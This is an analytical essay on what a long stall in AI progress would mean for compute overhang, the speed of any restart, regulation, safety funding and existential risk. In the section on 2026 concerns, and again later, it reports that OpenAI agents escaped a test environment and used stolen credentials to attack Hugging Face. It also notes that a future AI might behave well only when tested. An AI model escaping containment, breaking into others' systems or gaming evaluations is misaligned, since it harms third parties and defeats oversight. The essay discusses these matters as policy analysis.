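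It is hard to tell from Epoch's data how much chip progress depends on AI spending. Quarterly spending on the AI chips in its data rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to about $60 billion in late 2025. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, though spending rose sevenfold in that time. It then grew roughly twofold a year as customers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. New chips take years to design, so extra money speeds up progress only after a delay, and one new generation is too little evidence to estimate by how much.

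The dependence on AI demand is probably considerable, because AI uses about half of TSMC's most advanced production. The example's five-year doubling time is a guess at what would happen without that demand, because chipmakers have never lost a customer of this kind and size.

At first, though, a crash could make chips cheaper. Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips, while Google designs its own and pays manufacturing partners to make them. By Epoch's figures, in late 2025 Google got about two and a half times as much performance per dollar from one of its chips as Nvidia's customers got from the GB300, then Nvidia's top seller. If Nvidia had to compete for a few remaining customers, its prices could fall sharply. But that gain would come only once, and it is worth little more than one doubling of performance per dollar.

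### Why developers might not be able to use it

Chips left idle at the start of a 20-year lull would be useless by the end, so nearly all of the overhang would have to come from new ones. If AI demand collapsed, chip companies would convert production lines to other products or close them, and suppliers of specialised parts would shrink. Developers with a promising new method might find chips cheap but have to wait years for factories to produce enough. The energy part of Leicht's overhang would survive better, because power stations last for decades and have other customers, but the skilled people would be harder to replace.

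The new method may also suit the chips badly. *On the Basis of Brain* (Prytkova and Vannuccini, 2020) describes how the standard design of general-purpose chips proved inefficient for AI, which prompted hardware companies to develop alternatives. Arab News reports that developers have moved further towards specialised chips as AI workloads have grown. These chips are fast because they do a few kinds of calculation very well. If a new method ran on them at a tenth of the old one's efficiency, a 256-fold gain would shrink to about 26-fold.

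The arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data centre chips has doubled in less than two years, but their memory has taken more than three years to double in size or speed. A method that constantly rewrote what it had learned might depend more on memory, so it would gain less from new chips than we would expect from the usual figures.

This objection weakens over a long lull. With few AI customers, chipmakers would design for other buyers, and their chips might become more general again. Researchers also tend to make progress with methods that run well on existing hardware, as AlexNet did on video-game graphics cards, so the next method might suit chips designed for another purpose.

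### Whether other technologies jumped after a pause

If overhangs were common, the history of technology should contain some. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies progress, Heninger (2023) searched several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. He looked for a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the trend. He found no good examples.

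The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't really resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could get them only after the first Boeing 707s entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They didn't quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Jet cars were a hobby for a few enthusiasts, so somebody might have built one earlier if the record had mattered more.

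Optical cables fit the pattern much better. Their capacity grew steadily, paused, and then caught up with the old trend. Heninger did not count this as an overhang because the pause had a technical cause. Each new generation of cable usually required one major change, but the fourth required three at once. Particle accelerators progressed similarly, slowing as each design approached its limits and speeding up after a new design arrived.

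Heninger left out cases like optical cables, where progress stopped for technical reasons until somebody found a new method. That was right for studying a deliberate pause, but the most likely kind of AI stall would follow the same pattern as optical cables, so his study is better evidence about bans than about plateaus. Optical cables show that a technology can catch up quickly after a technical obstacle, although we can't tell from one example how often that happens.

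A reader of AI Impacts also objected that AI may be held back mainly by compute, which could keep getting cheaper while AI stalled. Many other technologies are held back mainly by research on the technology itself, so waiting wouldn't help them. AI Impacts had already partly answered this. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's specialised chips, so a stall in AI could slow their progress. Fast cars, by contrast, were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, which improved just as quickly without them.

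Another reader suggested warships. Treaties limited battleship construction between the world wars, and the United States then built aircraft carriers rapidly. Heninger looked at fleet sizes and found an apparent overhang for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that some of the data were wrong by a factor of ten. The war explains most of the American building anyway, since the navy would have ordered carriers with or without the treaties.

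### The same dispute over deliberate pauses

Opponents of a deliberate pause in AI often argue that it would create an overhang. If governments banned progress for five years and then lifted the ban, developers could immediately train much larger models, and researchers would have less time to study each generation. But compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, so it would only quadruple during the ban, which is about how much training compute has recently grown each year. Developers might also gain by testing new algorithms on small models during the ban and saving the best ones for large models later.

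AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect a slower restart. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, partly because the coalition that won it still exists and the industry that opposes it has grown weaker. In 1974, for example, the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on guidelines the next year and went back to work, but the rules have remained stricter than they were before the halt. A ban would also scare off investors and researchers, and the researchers would return more slowly than the investors.

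Nuclear power is a useful comparison. Its supporters say looser regulation could make reactors about ten times cheaper to build, as cheap as they were in the 1960s. If they believed in a full overhang, they would expect reactors to become about a million times cheaper, as if prices had kept falling at their 1960s rate until today.

Some of these reasons also apply to an unplanned stall. Investors and students would leave, and chipmakers would lose customers. But governments would have no ban to lift, and the stall could end as soon as one group made a new method work. During a pause, developers would already know their next step and could keep their teams together. A pause could end in a more sudden burst of activity than a stall, although a short pause would leave developers less unused computing power.

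### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

The calculations so far assume that the new method needs about as much computing as language models do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks it could need far less. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never become AGI, and that a more brain-like kind of AI eventually will.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain must also fit into a fairly small genome. Yet this one design allowed people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so he concludes that there is a powerful and fairly simple algorithm left to discover.

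He guesses that training such a system would take 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that in a little over three weeks. Ten H100s cost about $260,000 in 2025, which tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford.

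Byrnes also thinks the last part of the work would go very fast. Once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. That research might last two years or almost no time. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, the same step takes millions of person-years.

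There would be little warning because of how such a system learns. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early on but, in Byrnes's view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, like AlphaZero, the program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. For years, language models would be better at everything it could do, so hardly anyone would use it or invest in it. By the time it could compete with them, most of the difficult work would be done.

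Researchers could develop brain-like AI during a lull, because they need little money for computing and neuroscience would continue for its medical uses. Byrnes calls the roughly 100,000 papers on the details of the brain a "neuroscience overhang", which AI researchers could draw on once they understood the outline of how it works. In 2025, he thought brain-like AI was probably 5 to 25 years away.

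Cheaper chips would hardly matter for training such a system, because today's are already cheap enough, but they would matter more for running it. Byrnes expects that as soon as the first human-level AI system exists, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of them at human speed. A slump in chip production would reduce that number but wouldn't prevent the jump.

In 2026, well-known researchers were putting billions of dollars behind alternatives to language models, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes. With so much money involved, many people would notice an early success. A crash could make one easier to miss by driving out the investors and leaving the work to a few small groups again.

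### The case for gradual progress

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that people usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. He thinks the first brain-like systems would probably be so inefficient that they would run only on huge clusters of chips. Developers might also combine them with language models, which would make them useful earlier. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone with far more hardware would train a system that automates a large part of AI research.

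He also doubts that a simple algorithm is quick to perfect. He argues that about 30 pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to bring such models to their present level. Go and chess programs took years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human level to well beyond the best human.

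A long lull would weaken this last argument. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a developer needs about two and a half to four years to increase it by 30 to 300 times. After 20 years of cheaper chips, a developer with the old budget could have 256 times as much compute from the start. It could then make most or all of that increase as fast as it could run the training. Greenblatt himself notes that developers could scale up a new method especially fast if the large data centres for language models were still standing, but that would help only after a short lull.

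Another commenter used evolution to argue against a sudden jump. Evolution works in small steps, and each step has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that are useful on their own. If so, researchers should get useful systems long before they have every part. Byrnes replied that a partial brain could be useful to an animal without doing anything a language model can't. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that the final parts would be easy to find, and finding them might take decades too.

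Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. He thought a less extreme jump was more likely, and gave about a 10% chance that a new method or algorithm would suddenly add the equivalent of two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Both numbers are his rough guesses, and he said the 3% was not very stable.

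Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, expects the smoothest restart. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that if language models stopped improving, the leading companies would spend a few months trying the alternatives they already know about, one would work, and progress would continue from the same point at about the same rate. This is plausible while those companies still have their money and staff. But in a stall of ten years or more, they would already have tried those alternatives and failed, so his argument is little help in predicting how such a stall would end.

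### When the restart would be slower, equal or faster

AI would advance more slowly after a lull than before it if the new method needed enormous training runs and the industry that could provide them had disappeared. In the bottom right corner of the table, the budget is a hundredth of what it was and chips get twice as good every five years, so developers would start with a sixth of the compute they had before the lull. Even if they tripled their spending every year, they would need about a year and a half to match their old training runs. They would also have fewer researchers looking for better algorithms.

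AI would advance about as fast as it did before the stall if funding returned at its old rate, chips kept improving, and the new method gained about as much from each increase in compute as language models did. AI Impacts thinks a similar or slower pace is most likely after a ban. The same is probably true after an investment crash, because investors would want to see results from each generation of models before paying for a larger one.

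A much faster restart would require developers to skip most of those generations. That could happen if the method worked so well in a small experiment that investors raised the budget a hundredfold within a year. Compute would then grow about 130-fold in that year, compared with four- or fivefold a year before the lull. To get enough chips, developers would probably have to rent data centres that other industries had built, and the chips in them would have to suit the new method. Byrnes's scenario requires none of this, because his system would need so little computing. In either case, the effects would spread faster if institutions had kept using AI throughout the lull.

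## What a lull would do to warnings, laws and safety funding

If AI stopped improving for several years, people who had warned about its dangers would lose credibility, and new safety laws would be harder to pass. Existing laws would mostly survive, though some might not cover whatever kind of AI came next. Private funding for safety research would probably shrink, because many donors own shares in AI companies.

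A fall in share prices doesn't necessarily have the same political effects as a plateau in what AI can do. In autumn 2026, AI shares fell while models kept improving, and politicians were more hostile to the industry than they had been a year earlier.

### How missed dates could discredit warnings

Leicht expects a plateau to make policymakers complacent. With few new abilities or harms in the news, they would be less willing to regulate AI, and companies would press them to remove safeguards to help the industry recover. People who had predicted great harm would seem to have raised a false alarm, and policymakers might distrust their new proposals as well as their old ones.

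A forecaster who misses a date should lose more credibility the more confident the forecast was. Suppose a policymaker gives two advisers equal weight. One puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, and the other puts it at zero. If 2030 passes without AGI, the first adviser's weight should fall from a half to 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or a third. If the first adviser had said 95%, it should fall to 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or about 5%.

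Most people don't track forecasts carefully. They may remember "AGI by 2030" and forget that the forecast gave it a 50% chance. They may also treat everyone who worries about AI as one group, in which case the most confident forecasters would damage the reputation of the rest. People who already regard AI safety as a cult would cite each predicted date that passed without AGI as further evidence.

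A missed date is also weaker evidence about danger than about timing. If engineers expect a dam to fail within ten years and it lasts eleven, that doesn't show the dam is safe. But a 20-year stall would justify doubting some warnings, especially those that assumed scaling would produce AGI.

Predictions that AGI is near may do harm even before anyone can check them. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who made such predictions to slow AI down sped it up instead, partly because they accepted the industry's hype. This is plausible, since a forecast of AGI within a few years is also a reason to invest in AI, but it is hard to test because investors had plenty of other reasons.

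Leicht advises advocates to hedge their predictions and say openly that progress might pause. The drawback is that warnings get more attention when they include a date.

### The reaction to GPT-5

The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 gave a small preview of how this might go. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had compared the model to a PhD-level expert in every subject and told a podcaster that it made him feel "useless relative to the AI". GPT-5 set records on benchmarks, but it had technical bugs. OpenAI also shut off access to its older models, then quickly restored it. Many users felt that GPT-5 was a step backward.

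Two of President Trump's advisers treated the disappointment over GPT-5 as a refutation of earlier warnings and forecasts. David Sacks declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan described the notion of imminent AGI as "effectively proven wrong". Both wanted few restrictions on AI companies, so their statements aren't evidence that GPT-5 changed anybody's mind, but they show how quickly opponents of regulation can use one disappointing product.

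In December, MIT Technology Review published an article based on interviews with 20 people who study or campaign on AI risk, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. None of the people quoted had given up. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish was relieved to have more time. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse.

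Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to the critics that the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence", because people would have to learn to control machines more capable than themselves whether those machines arrived in 2030 or 2060. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought many people should be working on the problem if AGI were possible even within 30 years.

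Russell is right that the argument doesn't need a date. But politicians use dates to decide what to deal with first, and some of the best-known warnings included one. Kokotajlo, for example, was lead author of the scenario "AI 2027". A decades-long stall could also outlast Toner's 30 years, so her reply works better for a short delay than a very long one.

The release of GPT-5 did limited political damage. Less than two months later, in September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first major American AI safety law. The lull was too short to test Leicht's account properly, because much better models soon followed.

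### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described a more general pattern in how Americans lose interest in public problems. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divided it into five stages:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public doesn't.
2. Some event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
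4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", a line that the policy scholar Matthew Cahn quotes in his summary.

Downs argued that public alarm mostly follows this cycle rather than how bad the problem is. He thought an issue was likely to fade if it hurt only a minority, if its causes also benefited many people, and if it was no longer exciting to watch. The risk of losing control of AI fits this description well. It has hurt few people so far, the same technology is useful to many, and during a plateau there would be little to watch.

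Downs based his model on his impressions of the environmental movement. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by recording 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak. For the environment, two thirds of the changes came in the 1970s and the rest in the 1960s.

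Activity was on average 66% higher after a peak than before it in the five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the two periods. Governments often replaced organisations but kept their tasks. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s.

These results suggest that a government body set up during an AI scare could outlast the scare. The 66% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because the whole federal government was growing. It also counts abolished organisations as activity, and an organisation that survives under a new name may not be doing useful work. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, shifting the emphasis towards security. This is a replacement of the kind Peters and Hogwood describe.

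### What worried people in 2026

Attention to AI rose sharply in 2026, for two largely separate reasons. The first was a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their restricted test environment and attacked Hugging Face, using stolen credentials to reach internal data and servers. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The second was that executives and engineers spent the summer and autumn warning about their own technology, in some cases as a threat to humanity, according to an Axios report relayed by the Greek news site iefimerida.

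The second reason was data centres. Few Americans had heard of them two years earlier, according to Associated Press' *How Data Center Controversies Have Transformed the Midterm Elections* (2026), but by August they were changing the election campaign. Conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups were on the same side. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, almost all negative, according to International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

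On 3 November, local voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In the other, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review for industrial projects.

Other counts differ, mainly because they include different measures, but the results clearly favoured limits. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 approved restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) uses a tally for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits.

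But the votes were less drastic than some headlines suggested. They were held in individual towns and counties, although The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) said in its title that all ten states had voted for bans. Many measures apply only to sites that need more than 25 megawatts, or last only 180 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*, more than 300 local bans had so far delayed just three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Developers expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. Protests have stopped other projects without a formal ban.

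Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that voters were mostly worried about their electricity bills, water and pollution. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In polls from before the election, however, voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). These findings are compatible because a person can call many things a major factor. Neither result measures how many voters feared losing control of AI.

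If a stall led companies to stop building data centres, most of the local anger would lose its cause, but the security incidents could continue because existing agents would still be able to break into computers. Concern about AI might then return briefly after each attack, much as in the last stage Downs described.

### Whether a crash could help to pass laws

Some campaigners think a market crash would be the best time to restrict AI. The forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that executives would be short of money and would struggle to fight off new rules, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. AI companies would also find it much harder after a crash to convince politicians that restrictions would destroy jobs and slow growth.

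According to the post, AI safety advocates probably wouldn't lead this campaign. Many of them have spent years advising institutions on the assumption that AI would soon become very powerful, which people would ridicule after a crash. The post's hope is for a broad coalition of artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and religious groups. It would probably care more about copying of creative work, product liability and working conditions than about AGI. Some of its rules could still slow AI development, for example by making training data harder to get.

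Readers of the post raised good objections. Investors are used to losing money on risky bets, so their losses might not cause much public outrage. People would keep using AI, and larger companies could buy the ones that failed. A developer could also quickly cut its training budget and survive on its existing products, helped by cheaper computing. The largest technology companies would still be rich enough to lobby.

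Events in autumn 2026 support part of the campaigners' case. The industry's main political fund, Leading the Future, lost the only competitive race it entered in the general election. Senator Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national halt to new data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress in January. In October, House progressives proposed a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the bubble burst.

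But the crash can't have caused most of this, because the backlash came first. In June, while AI shares were rallying, Birnbaum and Allison's *Data centres to deepfakes* described growing resentment of AI in both parties. The election then helped push shares down, and Japan's Nikkei index fell more than 4% the next day. Falling shares may have made politicians bolder, but there is little evidence for this.

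The companies were not especially weak either. Anthropic raised a record sum two weeks after the election. Capital B reports that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1 on the ballot measures, though the figure comes from a group that opposes data centres. The companies still lost, so the industry's problem in November was more unpopularity than lack of money.

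Autumn 2026 was also a poor test of what would happen in a stall. Models were still improving, and people had just seen AI agents attack a real company, so warnings about powerful AI were hard to dismiss. A plateau would make them easier to dismiss. Leicht fears that if a crash also caused a recession, politicians might worry more about reviving growth than about restricting the companies that had once provided it.

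Any political opening may be brief, and it had produced little national law by early December. Time magazine didn't expect sweeping federal regulation soon, and Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. If the opening lasts only a year or two, campaigners would do well to use it to push for rules that stay in force unless repealed.

### Which rules would last

A rule is most likely to survive a lull if somebody has to do something difficult to remove it. The table compares several kinds.

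| Measure | What it would take to end it | Main weakness in a lull |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | New EU legislation | Delays, or a new kind of AI that falls below its compute threshold |
| State laws such as SB 53 | A new state law, or an act of Congress that overrides the states | The same compute problem, and fewer companies large enough for the main duties |
| Ten-year ban on the thirstiest data centres in part of Kansas | Another public vote, or the end of the ten years | Nobody may want to build there |
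| Local 180-day halts | Nothing, since they expire | They would end before most lulls did |
| June 2026 executive order | The president's signature | A new president may see no need for it |
| White House safety accord | A company's decision to ignore it | Safeguards cost money, and revenue may be falling |

A president can cancel an executive order as easily as issue one. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. On 2 June, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, he ordered officials to identify the most powerful new models and require a 30-day security analysis before their general release. The accord that leading AI companies made with him in September is weaker still because it is voluntary.

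The EU AI Act is much harder to remove. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on a new law, and they would have little reason to do so if interest in AI had faded. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to an EU office with its own staff. But lawmakers can weaken the Act without repealing it, and they have already postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI.

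California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. The main threat to both laws is Congress, because Trump wants a federal law that would override state rules on AI. Companies struggling through a lull could argue that they can't afford to comply with dozens of different state rules.

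These laws also rely on training-compute thresholds, so they could still be in force after a long stall but not apply to the system that ended it. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Byrnes's brain-like AI would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is 500 times less than the European threshold and 5,000 times less than the Californian one.

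Officials could fix this in time if they noticed. The European Commission can change its threshold, and it can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. California's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the state's definitions. After 15 quiet years, though, the people writing those reviews might have little expertise and little reason to look for unusual research.

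This is why Leicht prefers building up regulators to writing detailed rules about today's systems. He wants governments to have experts who can follow AI research, gain access to companies' systems and recognise a new approach early. His argument is convincing for a stall, since nobody in 2026 can write good rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The methods that make language models safer may not work on it either. But a government has to keep paying these experts when they seem to have nothing to do, and a finance ministry could cut their budget more easily than parliament could repeal a law.

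Incident reporting would help such an office survive a lull, because it gives staff regular work and produces a record of real accidents that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of AGI.

### Safety donors and AI shares

Much of the money for AI safety research outside companies comes from people who became rich through technology. Todd (2024), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out in *AI stocks could crash* that this money depends on the value of AI shares. He gave the example of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, which still seemed to have investments in Meta. Other donors held stakes in Anthropic.

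Other shares would probably fall at the same time. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, 60% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. If AI shares fell by half and everything else fell by a fifth, the donor would have $620 million left. Grants at the same rate would drop from $50 million a year to $31 million.

The donor could also keep giving $50 million. Even if the remaining investments earned nothing, the money would last 12 years. A short slump therefore doesn't have to interrupt research, but it would be harder to keep funding research through a 20-year stall. Donors might also change their minds about the cause. Todd worried that falling donations, public ridicule and low morale could make one another worse.

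Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy known as mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise and the donors will have more money when it is most urgently needed. If AI stalls, they will have less money but more time. In a reply to a reader, Todd imagined that AI companies grew from 5% of a broad share index to 50%. AI shares would have done ten times as well as the index, and all other shares about half as well. A donor who owned no AI shares would have about a nineteenth as much as one who owned only AI shares.

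One reader objected that this creates a conflict of interest, because donors who profit from AI companies may be reluctant to support strong restrictions on those companies. Todd shared the concern but was not sure it outweighed the benefit of the money.

The hedge also fails if AI shares fall but the risk from AI doesn't. *Does EA’s funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a short forum post about effective altruist donors, argues that the shares might crash just when AI is going badly and safety work needs more money. It concedes that a fall might simply mean AI has turned out less powerful than expected. That was not why shares fell in 2026, so some donors had less money even though the problem had become more urgent.

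Donors with Anthropic shares did much better. The company's listing valued it at around $1.5 trillion, and its seven founders sold more than 23 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would be about $1.5 billion of that before tax, though they could give it to any cause.

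Nobody seems to have published a reliable total for AI safety funding since the listing, so it's unclear how much of it depends on Anthropic. The proportion has probably grown, which would make safety research outside companies more dependent on how well a single developer does. Donors who want their money to last through a stall could sell some of their shares now and put the proceeds into safer investments, although they would have less to give if AI shares kept rising.

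Safety research inside AI companies depends on their finances even more directly. When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He made that promise when money was plentiful. In a long slump, managers who answer to shareholders would have to choose between safety staff and the products that brought in revenue.

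A government institute's budget doesn't automatically fall with the Nasdaq, but ministers could cut it if they decided that AI was no longer urgent. Research groups with both public and private money would have more secure funding than those with only one source, unless a market crash and a plateau in AI progress came at the same time.

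## Whether extra decades would lower the risk

A 20-year stall would give people more time to make advanced AI safe. It would also expose them to 20 more years of other dangers. After the stall, AI might arrive faster and come from less careful developers. The effect on total risk would depend mostly on how much useful safety work people did in the meantime.

Risk here means the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's future.

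### How more time could help

A stall would give safety researchers more time to learn how to control systems more capable than people. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. At that rate, a 20-year stall would lower the chance by 20 points.

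The paper calls these estimates very uncertain, and they are probably too hopeful for a stall. They assume steady progress, with more people joining the field as the easiest problems run out, but some researchers would probably leave during a stall. According to the paper, safety work should also become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system, but they would lose that confidence in a stall.

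Some research takes a long time however many people work on it. In a 2014 essay on when to work on reducing existential risk, Ord compared such research to building a skyscraper, where builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. If a safety problem needed five successive four-year stages, hiring more people at the last minute wouldn't help much, but a 20-year stall would. Ord was less certain of this argument than of his others, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

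International agreements are slow too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs. An AI treaty might take as long, since governments would need reliable ways to check that nobody was secretly training a powerful model. But governments negotiated over nuclear weapons while several countries were building them, and they would have less reason to start negotiating over AI during a stall.

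*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also suggests that genetic engineering could eventually produce more intelligent researchers. They would speed up both AI and safety work, but according to the paper, safety might gain more because it depends more on foresight and less on trial and error. This would matter only in a very long stall, since children born at the start of a 20-year stall would just be reaching adulthood when it ended.

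### Which safety work would last

Most safety research on today's language models would still be useful if the stall ended with better language models, but some of it would be wasted if the stall ended with a different kind of AI. For example, a safety researcher in 1985 would probably have studied expert systems, and a method for finding contradictions among their hand-written rules would be no help with GPT-4.

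Interpretability is the most exposed to this problem. Researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, for example by finding a pattern that appears when the model is about to lie. Detailed findings about one model may be of little use for the next, even within the same paradigm. The tools used to produce those findings should last longer, and might work on any large neural network. But they would be harder to use on a brain-like system that kept learning, because its internal patterns could change while people were using it.

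General theory should last much better. A proof that certain goals give a system a reason to resist being switched off applies to any system that meets its assumptions, whatever it runs on. But such results may be too abstract to help anyone build a safe machine. The economist Robin Hanson argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people who usefully anticipate a problem normally have a concrete design to work from.

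Evaluation methods look more practical. METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take human experts, so it could measure a system unlike a language model. Researchers could also reuse much of what they have learned about keeping an agent inside a test environment. But the individual tests would go out of date, and a new kind of AI might be better at recognising when it was being tested and behaving well only then.

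Trained people are the most adaptable, but they age. A researcher who was 35 at the start of a 20-year stall would be 55 at the end. The field would survive only if these researchers could train students, and the students would need some prospect of a job.

Ord's essay supports recruiting and training researchers first when the danger is far away. He argued that we are "nearsighted" about time, so research on a specific distant danger may address the wrong problem, or one that later tools would make much easier to solve. He thought it quite plausible that such research is less than a tenth as valuable if done early. But work that attracts more people, improves their skills or corrects the field's direction could be ten times as valuable if done early, because its effects build up.

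These ratios are guesses, and Ord wrote when he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. A long stall would bring back a wait of about that length, but nobody would know when the stall would end. This uncertainty is a reason to keep doing some specific research. Ord credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with the argument that if danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra hour of work will have been especially valuable.

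If AI stalls, this favours keeping evaluation teams and training programmes running, along with enough theory and interpretability research for the students to learn from. An organisation that spent everything on mapping current language models would be betting that the same paradigm would return after the stall.

### Whether to save the money instead

Hanson would go further and save most of the money. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he argued that people have usually learned to control a technology by studying in detail how it works, and that money invested now will pay for much more analysis later. At a return of 3.5% a year after inflation, a fund would double in 20 years.

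He also thinks people can build a research field too early. In the 2019 interview, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to set up a field to study nuclear war. They would have known too little to do anything useful, and their successors would have had to keep the field going for more than nine centuries.

At the time, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Progress since then makes that estimate look too long, but a stall would revive his argument, because safety researchers would again be preparing for a system nobody could describe.

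Hanson acknowledged the main exception, which is that people would have to do all their work beforehand if advanced AI arrived suddenly and they could no longer influence it afterwards. He thought this unlikely because most innovation comes in many small steps. Byrnes's brain-like AI would arrive suddenly, so anyone who takes that scenario seriously has a reason not to wait.

Several years might not be enough to restart a field that had closed down. Ord thought a movement could grow by a double-digit percentage each year in its early stages. At 20% a year, it would take about 13 years to grow tenfold. A donor could therefore save part of the money and use the rest to keep a small field alive, since expanding it later would be much faster than starting again.

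### How a delay could make things worse

Public attention would probably fade during a stall, and cheaper computers could make the later transition faster. The people in charge of that transition might also be less careful.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that cheap hardware would let many more groups build superintelligence. A small company might have no safety team, and regulators would find it harder to notice than a company with giant data centres. With more groups competing, each would have more reason to cut corners. In the worst case the paper considers, anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer.

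Having many developers isn't certain to be worse than having today's companies in charge. Those companies have safety teams, but their agents still broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. More developers would probably raise the risks of misuse and loss of control, but they would also make it harder for one company or government to use AI to take power.

If investors moved their money from AI to another technology, that technology could bring dangers too. Fusion power seems unlikely to threaten humanity's survival, but a boom in biotechnology might. Advances in synthetic biology could eventually let small groups make a deadly virus, whereas only a few governments have ever been able to build nuclear weapons. Better biotechnology would also improve vaccines and treatments, so the boom's effect would depend on which parts of the field received the money.

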